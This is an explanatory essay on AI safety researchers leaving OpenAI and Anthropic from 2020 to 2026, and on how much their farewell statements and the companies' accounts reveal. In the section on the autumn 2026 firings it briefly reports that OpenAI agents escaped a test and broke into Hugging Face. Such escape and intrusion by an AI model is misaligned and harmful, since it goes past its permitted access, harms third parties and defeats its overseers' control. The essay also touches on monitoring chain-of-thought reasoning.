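# Safety researchers who leave AI labs and say it was not over safety

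## What counts as leaving without protest

In August 2024 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and its head of alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend), left for Anthropic, a rival AI company. In his farewell, he called the decision personal and wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research (Goldman, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, 2025).

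OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both employ researchers to work out how AI systems could do harm and to prevent it. Many of these researchers have left since 2020. Some blamed their employer when they left. Others, much like Schulman, said they wanted to get back to technical work or try something new, and mentioned no disagreement over safety. In some cases the company gave the explanation, citing a reorganisation. Such explanations are hard to judge, partly because people disagree about what would make one false.

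### The job, and why outsiders watch who leaves it

Part of the work shapes how a model behaves. Schulman helped lead OpenAI's post-training team, according to CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To ‘Gain New Perspectives’*. Post-training adjusts a model after it has learned from a large body of text and before the public uses it. At Anthropic, the philosopher Amanda Askell leads the team responsible for Claude's character, a task she described in W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* as mostly "teaching the models what it is to be good". Her colleague Jared Kaplan developed a technique for this called constitutional AI, which uses an explicit list of principles to guide a model's training and evaluation, so that developers rely less on people correcting its answers one by one (described briefly in Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo*, 2026).

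Other researchers measure what a model could do if someone misused it. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to test its most advanced models for catastrophic risks from cyberattacks, biological threats and increasingly autonomous systems. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first model to get that rating, and said it had delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened protections. Safety findings can therefore delay a product. People in these jobs probably argue with colleagues about launches routinely, so an outsider can learn less from the fact that an argument took place than it might seem.

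Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, later at OpenAI, worked on keeping models open to inspection. They co-led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, describes their efforts inside OpenAI to stop companies from adopting designs that would hide this reasoning from people.

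Outsiders can see very little of this, and even specialist auditors get only a partial view. According to the same story, Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, "employee-like access" but excluded model architectures (the internal designs), and OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share from OpenAI's own pilot. Journalists and legislators see far less than METR does, but they can see who leaves. Fortune (2024) treated the departures as clues to how carefully OpenAI handles the risks of its technology, and Hetzner (2024) wrote in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* that they raised the question of whether the safety team was being hollowed out. A Gizmodo writer, listing the exits of OpenAI's safety leaders up to July 2026, denied being the world's premier "OpenAI Kremlinologist". The comparison is fair, because Kremlinologists were Western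 analysts who guessed at Soviet politics from real but limited evidence, such as who stood next to whom at parades.

### Three claims that people run together

A safety dispute is a disagreement between a researcher and the company's leaders over how to handle risks from its AI systems. When someone says that a researcher "left over safety", they may mean any of these:

- A safety dispute existed.
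- The dispute contributed to the departure: it was among the things that moved the researcher to go, and without it they would have stayed, or gone later, or been less inclined to go.
- The dispute was the main reason: it weighed more than anything else.

If a dispute was the main reason someone left, it must have existed and contributed to the decision. But proof that a dispute existed does not show that it contributed, and a true statement that a dispute was not the main reason does not rule one out.

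Dana, an invented researcher, runs pre-release testing at an AI company. In March she asks for six weeks to test a new model, and her bosses give her two. She argues for more time but loses, and the model ships. In June a university in her home town offers her a post, just as her father falls ill, and she accepts. She would rank her father's illness far above her other reasons for leaving. But the argument in March had soured the job for her, and without it she would have asked for six months' leave and come back. She writes in a farewell post, "The disagreement over testing is not the main reason I'm going. I want to be near my family."

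That is true, but there was also a dispute, and it helped end her time at the company. If she had written the shorter "I'm not leaving over testing", many readers would have thought the dispute played no part, when she might have meant only that it was not the deciding factor.

If Dana had instead accepted the university's offer in February and kept quiet about it until June, her exit would still have followed the March row by three months, but the two would be unrelated. An outsider who learned of the row from a leak would very likely assume they were connected.

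It helps, then, to ask which claims a denial rules out and which it leaves open. Schulman's denial was explicit, meaning that he named a possible cause (lack of support for alignment research) and said it was not why he left. He went further than Dana by also saying that OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in that research. His message does not show whether he disagreed with them about something else, such as a launch. Goldman's report contains no sign that he did.

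### Sorting the exits

A non-protest exit is a departure that the leaver or the company publicly presents as not caused by a dispute over safety, either by explicitly denying such a dispute or by giving a different reason. Aleksander Madry, who had earlier run OpenAI's Preparedness team, gave a different reason without an explicit denial when he left the company in May 2026. He wrote that he wanted to build what comes next in AI's transformation of the economy, according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's "chief futurist" and former head of its Mission Alignment team, said in July 2026 that he had been considering the move for some time and thought he could work on AI safety from outside a leading lab, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026).

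In an openly critical exit, the person leaving publicly cites the employer's conduct on safety as a reason. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon is included for comparison, since he did pretraining research, which builds a model's basic abilities, and was not a safety researcher in the narrow sense. Infobae reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major releases, quit in October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic that blamed the company's culture.

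In a mixed exit, the person leaving warns about AI in general or cites the limits of the job, but does not blame the employer and may even explicitly clear it. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's team on readiness for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) until he resigned in October 2024. He wrote that substantial gaps in readiness remained, and that OpenAI's leaders would not find his view of the current state of readiness controversial. He also wrote that he would work on AI policy for the rest of his career.

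Mrinank Sharma's exit is harder to classify. He headed safeguards research at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026 with a letter that said "the world is in peril". Reporters gave different accounts of his reasons from the same letter. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* says he left because of that fear. Entrepreneur's *Researchers Leave OpenAI, Anthropic With Dire Warnings* (2026) says he did not specify why he was leaving. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) highlights a line about constant pressure to set aside what matters most, which comes close to an accusation. But Sharma also wrote that he was proud of his work there and felt called to writing and poetry. "Mixed" seems the right label, though someone who gives more weight to the line about pressure could reasonably call the exit critical.

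A few departures can't be classified. Goldman found no explanation for Schulman's departure from Anthropic after only five months. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* says that Anthropic's founders cited "governance concerns" when they left OpenAI, but that phrase is too vague to show whether they left over safety.

All these labels describe what people said in public. None describes a motive, so a non-protest exit may still have a dispute behind it.

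A record of a departure should also include who gave the reason for it. Schulman wrote about his own motives, which he knows better than anyone, even if he had reasons to be tactful. A company knows what its managers decided, but it can only report or guess why an employee resigned. But when a company fires someone, it knows its reason and the employee has to infer it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It told the Wall Street Journal that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had dismissed them "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this. OpenAI's denial covers the reason for the firings but not whether there had been a disagreement. Korbak says he had complained internally that METR would get too little access.

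Some companies describe a departure without denying that it was over safety. When Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, left OpenAI in July 2026, its research chief Mark Chen told staff that safety teams would now report to a joint head of research and safety. Chen argued for the new structure and thanked Heidecke. The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) quotes no reason from Heidecke.

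### The main cases, 2020 to 2026

| Date | Person | Employer | Role | Stated reason | Type of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Dario Amodei and other founders of Anthropic | OpenAI | Research and policy staff | Governance concerns | Unclear |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | Chief scientist, co-lead of Superalignment | None specific; voiced confidence in OpenAI | Non-protest |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Co-lead of Superalignment | Products had taken priority over safety | Openly critical |
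| Aug 2024 | John Schulman | OpenAI | Head of alignment science | Focus on alignment, hands-on work | Non-protest (leaver's denial) |
| Oct 2024 | Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Head of AGI Readiness | AI policy work; gaps in readiness | Mixed |
| Feb 2025 | John Schulman | Anthropic | Researcher | None reported at the time | Unclear |
| Feb 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Head of Safeguards Research | A world "in peril"; writing and poetry | Mixed |
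| Feb 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Researcher | Advertising in ChatGPT and the risk of manipulation | Openly critical |
| May 2026 | Aleksander Madry | OpenAI | Former head of Preparedness | Work on AI in the economy | Non-protest |
| July 2026 | Joshua Achiam | OpenAI | Chief futurist | Long-considered move; safety work outside a lab | Non-protest |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | OpenAI | Head of safety systems | Reorganisation | Non-protest (company's account) |
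| Sept 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Pretraining researcher | Irresponsible conduct by both employers | Openly critical |
| Autumn 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang | OpenAI | Safety researchers | Company: mishandling of sensitive information | Dismissal (company's denial, disputed) |
| Oct 2026 | David Robinson | OpenAI | Lead writer of safety reports | Broken company culture | Openly critical |

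### Two opposite errors

Not every exit is a hidden protest, but press summaries encourage that reading because they tend to give a group of leavers one shared motive. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* says that OpenAI's departing safety staff often cite a lack of investment in safety. Some did, but Schulman said the opposite. Semafor writes, without naming them, that two key members of Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling AI much smarter than people, quit in 2024 and accused the company of putting money ahead of safety. If it means the team's two leaders, the description fits only Leike. Sutskever, whose exit Metz reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2024), said in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI.

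People also often leave AI companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Expansión's list includes the head of OpenAI's Sora video team and its technology chief for business applications, who both left in April 2026, its revenue chief, who announced her exit in August, and its marketing chief, who stepped down to recover from cancer. None of them had a safety job, so even a company with no safety disputes would lose some safety researchers each year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained that August, and that he thought people were "individually giving up". That is a large loss in a few months, but estimating how much of it was protest would require the departure rate among other employees, which he did not give. The Gizmodo writer was suspicious about Heidecke's departure but conceded that there was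 no direct evidence for a darker explanation.

Staying at a lab is not a clear sign of a researcher's views on safety either. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Coxon resigned, key staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. One of them, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to La Nación. If people that worried can stay, we can't tell from a resignation alone how dangerous the person leaving thinks the work is.

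It is also a mistake to take every farewell at face value, because people tend to be polite when they leave. They may need a reference, they have friends who still work at the lab, and some have signed a non-disparagement clause, which contractually forbids them to criticise the company. A warm farewell is therefore weak evidence that a researcher left contented, since a discontented one who wants no trouble will also write warmly.

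Assuming a hidden protest and believing every farewell both keep people from learning from the evidence. People who assume a hidden protest can take a bitter farewell as confirmation and a friendly one as a sign of pressure, so nothing a departing researcher writes could count against their theory. Those who believe every farewell stop looking too early. For example, Leike's first public message in May 2024 was only "I resigned," and he explained why a few days later.

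## What the farewell statements say and deny

Schulman wrote his August 2024 farewell for his colleagues at OpenAI and posted it on X the same day. The short note has nearly all the usual elements of such farewells: what he wanted to do next, a denial that he was leaving over a lack of support for alignment research, praise for the company and good wishes to those who stayed. His first readers included OpenAI's alignment researchers, who knew how well the company supported their work.

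### Schulman's note, clause by clause

John Schulman began his farewell statement by saying that he wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and "return to hands-on technical work". He expected to work at Anthropic alongside people "deeply engaged with the topics" that most interested him. *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces the whole paragraph from his statement.

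His wish for hands-on work is easy to believe. NBC DFW reported that he was to join a safety and security committee advising the board, in addition to his post-training job. Those duties would probably have kept him in meetings for much of the week.

It is harder to see why Schulman, OpenAI's head of alignment science, had to leave to focus on alignment. His other duties may have taken too much of his time. He may also have preferred the people at Anthropic, as his remark about them suggests. One of them was Leike, who replied to Schulman's post, "Very excited to be working together again!" If Schulman left partly to follow colleagues like Leike, then a safety dispute contributed to his departure, but it was Leike's dispute rather than his own. Schulman's note is consistent with this guess but doesn't confirm it.

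Schulman then wrote, "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI." On its own, this sentence leaves open whether support was lacking. But he began the next sentence with "On the contrary" and wrote that "company leaders have been very committed to investing in this area". So he denied both that a lack of support had caused his exit and that there was any such lack. It would be strange for a colleague to take him to mean that leaders were committed to investing but invested very little, though his wording technically allows it.

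He also called the decision "a personal one" and said it was based on how he wanted to focus his efforts in the next phase of his career. "Personal" here refers to his preferences about work, and he doesn't mention family or health. The word adds little to the denial, because a resignation after a bitter quarrel is also a personal decision.

The rest of the note is mostly goodwill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, quotes Schulman's confidence that OpenAI and his former teams would "continue to thrive without me". Wccftech quotes two more remarks, that post-training "is in good hands" and that a team was "coming together with some promising projects". Wccftech took both to be about post-training, but Schulman was referring to the alignment team in the second. "Coming together" usually describes a team that is new or being rebuilt, and OpenAI had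 disbanded Superalignment less than three months earlier. The compliment could therefore mean that OpenAI was repairing its alignment work after a bad spring, but it is also consistent with OpenAI never having neglected that work.

### How far the denial reaches

A reader can test what a denial covers by imagining a particular dispute and asking whether the departing researcher could still have truthfully written the same words if it had happened.

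Schulman's denial would be false if he had left because OpenAI's leaders refused to give alignment researchers enough computing power or to hire people for alignment research.

Schulman could have written the same denial even if he had wanted to hold back a model for more testing and had lost the argument, because leaders who fund alignment research generously can still launch a product sooner than their head of alignment science would like. He could also have written it after a dispute about governance, such as whether the board had enough power over the chief executive, Sam Altman, or after losing trust in Altman himself. These cases are hypothetical, and none of the reports on his exit describes such a dispute.

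People were arguing about these subjects when Schulman left, but he did not address the arguments. In its report on his exit, NBC DFW mentioned an earlier claim by Helen Toner, a former board member, that Altman had given the board incorrect information about the company's formal safety processes. It also mentioned that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the board's November 2023 attempt to remove Altman and found that concern about product safety had not motivated it. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted speculation on social media that Altman was the reason employees were leaving.

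Little can be inferred from his not mentioning Altman's conduct. A farewell note isn't expected to cover every subject, and a head of alignment science would naturally mention support for alignment research. He might have left out Altman's conduct because it troubled him, or because he never thought to include it.

The scope of the denial also matters when comparing Schulman with Leike, who wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune reported. In that line Leike was complaining about how the company ranked safety against products, while Schulman was describing its investment in one kind of research. Both could be right, because a company could double its alignment budget and still put launch dates ahead of safety whenever the two conflicted. The statements would contradict each other only if Leike had meant that leaders gave alignment research too few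 resources, and if they had still been doing so in August.

Paraphrase can easily hide this difference. Wccftech summarised Schulman as saying that his decision did not come from "any lack of focus on alignment at OpenAI". A lack of focus is a broader charge than a lack of support, since executives can fund a research team well while focusing on something else. Someone who read only the summary would wrongly believe that Schulman had cleared OpenAI of roughly what Leike had accused it of.

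### Three farewells that deny less

Lilian Weng, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, resigned in November 2024. She told colleagues that after seven years she felt ready for a reset and wanted to explore something new. She neither suggested nor denied that safety was a reason. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had made a similar statement in September, saying she wanted to "create the time and space to do my own exploration", as Goldman reported.

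Wanting something new is a reason that is almost impossible to disprove. Someone might want that after getting bored, becoming exhausted, receiving a better offer or losing an argument about a launch.

Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reported that Richard Ngo resigned the week after Weng. He wrote that the events of the past year had made it "harder for me to trust that my work here would benefit the world". Since at least one safety researcher at OpenAI felt able to express distrust in a farewell at that time, it is slightly more likely that Weng would have said something if she had felt the same. But she was an executive, and a complaint from her about safety would have reflected on her own department and on the people she was leaving in charge of it.

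Weng gave a far more specific reason when she left her next company, the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, in July 2026. She wrote that stress and workload had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically", according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. Reporters could test this explanation, which they could not have done with "something new". The Next Web immediately questioned whether her new job, back at OpenAI, was really the calmer one she had said she wanted.

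Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, also gave specific reasons when he announced in July 2023 that he was stepping down. Trust and safety deals mostly with harmful content and the misuse of products. In his LinkedIn post he wrote that OpenAI was going through "a high-intensity phase in its development — and so are our kids". He planned to teach his children to swim and ride bikes that summer, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role*. He decided to leave after attending TrustCon, a conference for people in his field, and hoped that being open about the choice would "help normalize it", as quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI loses its trust and safety leader*. He also wanted to help smaller companies and people early in their careers. OpenAI said that he would keep advising it until the end of the year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's head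 of trust and safety steps down* (2023).

Bonk (2023), in *OpenAI's trust and safety lead is leaving the company*, remarked of the family explanation, "Yes, that's what they always say", but added that Willner backed it up with details. Bonk was right to give him credit for them, because details give friends and colleagues a chance to notice if the story is untrue, which a bare mention of family does not. But they are much better evidence that the family reason was real than that it was the only one, as in Dana's case, where the father really was ill and the argument over testing also mattered.

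TheWrap pointed out that Willner's post did not address an investigation of OpenAI by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The Verge reported that the FTC had opened the investigation only the week before. Bonk noted that it covered a bug that had leaked users' private data, which was close to Willner's own area. His silence is hardly evidence either way, because a head of trust and safety would be unwise to discuss a live investigation of his employer on LinkedIn, whether or not it had anything to do with his leaving. Willner also wrote that he had found it harder and harder to do his share at home in the months after ChatGPT launched. If his account is accurate, the difficulty began well before the FTC news.

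Joshua Achiam's farewell of July 2026 is the hardest to interpret, partly because two versions of it exist. According to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarises a Wired report, he told staff that his departure was not tied to one specific incident. This denial is narrow, because people can lose faith in an employer without any single incident. Ngo, for example, wrote that he had "gradually realised" how much harder it was to help make AGI go well.

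*任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (秦, 2026), a Chinese report, quotes Achiam's public post in translation. Achiam wrote that he had no particular reason for leaving, that he had been thinking about it for a long time, and that the moment now felt right. He added that the world had now glimpsed part of the secret, so people could also serve the mission from outside the leading labs.

People rarely mean "no particular reason" literally, and often say it when they have several reasons and don't want to go through them. Read literally, it would exclude much more than "no one incident", because a slow loss of trust would be a reason. His point about working outside a lab is also inconclusive. He explained why it had become possible to do the work elsewhere, but did not say that it had become harder at OpenAI.

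Changes to Achiam's job may or may not explain why he left. Early in the year, OpenAI disbanded the team he led, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported, and he then spent less than six months as chief futurist. But "a long time" could refer to those months or to several years. Some evidence suggests that he was willing to speak up. Achiam testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that Musk had once publicly called him a jackass during a heated argument about AI safety. Colleagues thanked him for standing up to Musk and gave him a trophy. He might therefore have said so if a safety dispute had driven him out. But the argument with Musk made him popular with his colleagues, and publicly attacking OpenAI in his last weeks there might not have.

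### Which words carry weight

Of these four people, Schulman took the biggest risk of being contradicted, because budgets, hiring records and allocations of computing power could disprove his claim about how the company's leaders had behaved. A week earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI was still committed to keeping 20% of its computing resources for safety initiatives, according to NBC DFW. "Safety initiatives" is a wider category than alignment research, but the promise includes a number that people can check. If records later showed that alignment researchers had received almost nothing, Schulman's praise of the leaders would look false or very generous.

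Outsiders couldn't see those records in 2024. Schulman's colleagues knew much more, and so did Leike, who knew how OpenAI had treated alignment research until May and was about to work with Schulman again. If Schulman had made a false claim, he could have lost the respect of the people he most wanted to work with. Leike did not object to the denial in the part of his reply that NBC DFW quoted. That is only weak support, since few people would publicly correct a new colleague in a welcome message.

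General praise is much less useful because it is routine in farewells. Willner wrote that he was proud of everything OpenAI had achieved while he was there. When Schulman left Anthropic in February 2025, he praised its "stimulating research environment" and his "kind and talented" colleagues, and thanked several of them by name. He praised both of the employers he left within six months, so his praise is weak evidence of how he felt about either. He said he was leaving Anthropic for another opportunity that he found extremely compelling. Goldman found no explanation for that exit, but this statement makes it a non-protest exit too.

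His sentence about investment in alignment differs from all this because it credits specific people with a specific action. He could easily have left it out and still written a gracious note.

### Does a denial invite suspicion?

Some readers will distrust Schulman's note for exactly that reason. If nothing was wrong, why did he bring it up?

The ordinary explanation for the denial is that he knew people would ask whether he was leaving over safety. Both leaders of Superalignment had left in May, and now the head of alignment science was leaving for the same rival that Leike had joined. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a sabbatical the same day. Reporters did make the connection, despite the denial. Harrison Dupré's *New (Old) Team* opened with "Another AI safety scientist has left OpenAI."

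People outside safety also issue such denials, and at least one has done so while being frank about the company's faults. *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked on OpenAI's coding assistant, left in June 2025 and said there was no drama behind his decision. He wanted a fresh start. He doesn't seem to have been covering up for the company, because in his essay *Reflections on OpenAI* he wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly" and listed what had broken, from internal communication to the way teams shipped products. He also thought the work might draw him back.

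Whether a denial should raise or lower our suspicion depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the denial is under one explanation than under another. Suppose 200 safety researchers leave their jobs, and a safety dispute contributed to the decision for half of them. In a year when nobody asks about disputes, perhaps 9 of the 100 researchers with a dispute deny having one, because it is on their minds, and perhaps only 3 of the other 100 do. A denial is then three times as likely from a researcher with a dispute as from one without. Three out of four denials come from researchers with a dispute, so in such a year a denial should raise our suspicion.

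After a run of public resignations, everyone who leaves expects to be asked whether safety was the reason. Suppose that 60 of the 100 contented leavers now write, as Schulman did, that they are not leaving over a lack of support for alignment research. Of the 100 leavers with a dispute, say that 50 had argued about launches and 50 about support for research. Those who argued about launches can write the same sentence truthfully, so they might do it as often as the contented leavers, which gives 30. Those who argued about research support would have to lie to write it, so most would probably choose something vaguer, like "ready for something new", and perhaps 5 would lie.

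| What lay behind the exit | Leavers | Number who write the denial | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety dispute | 100 | 60 | 63% |
| Dispute over launches | 50 | 30 | 32% |
| Dispute over support for research | 50 | 5 | 5% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the scope of a denial matters. Reading the note lowers our estimate of the chance that this leaver had a dispute over research support from 25% to about 5%. The chance that no dispute contributed rises from 50% to 63%, so the denial is mildly reassuring overall. But contented leavers are still twice as common as those who argued about launches, so the denial doesn't help us distinguish between these two groups.

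If contented and angry researchers are equally likely to write that the time feels right, ten such farewells are no better evidence of motive than one. In August 2026 Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described a "spate of departures" from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, including Achiam, Heidecke and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams there. So many exits in one summer may well be significant, but growth alone also produces more farewells. French-Owen wrote that OpenAI went from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in his year there.

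The most important figure in the table is the 5, which stands for the leavers who would lie directly to colleagues who might know better. If company pressure or money raised that figure to 30, all three groups would write the denial equally often, and we could learn nothing from it.

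## How companies explain the exits

On 25 September 2024, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and the research executives Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph announced that they were leaving. Sam Altman wrote in a note to staff, which he also posted on X, that the three had made their decisions amicably and independently of each other. He said that, given the timing of Murati's decision, it made sense to announce everything at once.

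Altman had an interest in how people interpreted that day's departures, as any employer does when senior staff leave. But employers also know things about an exit that outsiders don't, and can't always publish them.

### Three resignations in one day

Altman's word "independently" rules out a coordinated walkout, which three exits in a day might suggest, but not a shared grievance, because people who have each lost faith in the same boss can resign without discussing it. "Amicably" describes how they parted, and Dana, the invented researcher who lost an argument over testing, would have parted amicably too. Altman's description could therefore be accurate whether or not a safety dispute contributed to any of the exits. He had no particular reason to address that question, since none of the three worked mainly on safety.

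He was better placed to say that the exits were amicable than that the three had decided independently. He would have known whether anyone had quarrelled with him, but he could know whether they had conferred only if they told him, and colleagues planning a joint exit might well have kept quiet about it. Any of them could have contradicted him in public, which gives the note some weight, though few executives would publicly dispute one word. Platformer reported that Zoph had returned to OpenAI by February 2026. That fits an amicable exit better than a bitter one, but he may have reconciled with the company in between.

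### Reorganisations

On the day of those resignations, Altman also announced that Joshua Achiam would lead a new mission alignment team to promote OpenAI's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. When OpenAI closed the team early in 2026, it moved the seven employees elsewhere in the company and made Achiam chief futurist. It presented the change as a routine reorganisation.

OpenAI's closure of its mission alignment team was routine in one sense, because the company keeps reorganizing its safety teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) lists two earlier closures, of Superalignment in May 2024 and AGI Readiness that October, and notes that mission alignment lasted 16 months. But critics object to this very pattern, so calling the closure routine is unlikely to reassure them. It would be more useful to know what the team's seven employees did next. The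 closure did little harm if they kept working on the same problems in other teams, but if they moved to unrelated products, OpenAI had stopped doing the work.

A company's explanation is easier to believe when the person who moved gives a matching one. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who took over OpenAI's Preparedness team in July 2024, announced the following April that he had become an intern on a team working on healthcare. He wrote that he had drifted away from hands-on work as a manager and hadn't committed any code for 11 years. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a spokesperson said that he was focusing on areas he was "really excited about" and that OpenAI had put all its safety governance under one committee. Candela stayed at the company, so this was not an exit, and he had reason to be tactful. Still, his explanation agrees with the company's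 and includes odd, specific details.

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. In July 2026 he told staff in a memo that he was leaving, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which summarises a Wired report. Neither Engadget nor The Next Web reports him giving a reason.

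Mark Chen explained the reorganisation, which put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. He said it was important to integrate safety work with the development of new models, so that it had "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The Next Web attributes these remarks to his memo to staff, while Engadget attributes them to a statement he gave Wired. In these remarks, he explained the safety teams' new place in the company but not why the man who ran them left.

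The reorganisation can't fully explain Heidecke's exit, because it did not abolish his job. OpenAI named Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems and began looking for a permanent successor. Heidecke may have decided to leave first, and Chen may then have used the vacancy to reorganise. Or Chen may have reorganised first, and Heidecke may have left because he disliked the result, perhaps for reasons of rank.

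Heidecke might also have disliked the reorganisation for safety reasons. The Next Web reports that critics say a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. Chen would reply that a team involved from the start has less need to block anything at the end. This is a disagreement about how to handle AI risks, so if Heidecke sided with the critics, his objection to the reorganisation was an objection about safety. No published evidence shows that he agreed with them.

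### The dismissals of autumn 2026

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and the company and the three former employees give opposite accounts of the decision.

All three had been prominent that summer. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR investigate, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact. Balesni was campaigning against models with hidden reasoning. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up. Over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for pacing.

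On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's model Astra, and OpenAI began looking for the leaker. According to the Hindustan Times, which carried the Wall Street Journal's account, security staff called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and METR had hired him to help with the Hugging Face inquiry. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

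The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). On 8 October the three dismissed employees published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and gave their accounts on X. OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a note that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) includes the company's statements to NPR.

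The table compares the two accounts. "Documented" means both sides have publicly accepted a point, "asserted" means a side claims it without published proof, and "undisclosed" means OpenAI has not made the detail public.

| Point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information | They mishandled it, more than once | They never gave confidential information to outsiders | Asserted by both; the information is undisclosed |
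| Signal | Not an approved channel, but not the sole reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages "basic security best practice" | Use documented; OpenAI's other reasons undisclosed |
| Contact with METR | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Korbak: OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR, which was his job | His role is documented; what he did wrong is undisclosed |
| An executive's email | No problem with the access itself | Wang: OpenAI cited repeated access, which she had asked IT to remove | Access documented; the offence undisclosed |
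| Further breach of trust | Significant, and absent from the researchers' letter | OpenAI gave them no written explanation | Asserted by OpenAI; content undisclosed |
| Motive | Not their safety concerns or speaking out | Korbak: his warnings about monitoring; Balesni: a pretext | Asserted by both |

There were almost certainly disagreements over safety. OpenAI's research leaders praised the three for their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". Korbak's internal complaint was about METR's access. On that issue, the Hindustan Times reports that Glaese wanted to protect OpenAI's intellectual property. The two sides disagree about whether any of this contributed to the firings.

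The same messages can be both safety work and a breach of information rules. Korbak was supposed to talk to METR. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and sent him a proposal with the company's secrets removed. According to Financial Express, the three wrote in their letter that OpenAI was making up its internal policies as the Hugging Face investigation went along. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying that contact with outsiders took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". If that is right, they may have broken a rule that nobody had clearly defined.

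OpenAI seems to be alleging something worse. Its research leaders wrote that they would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which implies they did not regard these as good-faith mistakes. The further breach of trust is the most serious part of their case, but nobody outside the company can assess it. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company did not say whether it had told the three what this breach was. If it had, their letter left out the main charge, and if it hadn't, they had no chance to answer it.

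Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the reasons OpenAI gave looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though the meetings were simultaneous. But one leak investigation can turn up three different offences, and a company may well hold all the meetings at once to stop people warning each other.

His point is stronger in Wang's case. She says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. OpenAI says the access was not the problem, so its complaint about her is unknown.

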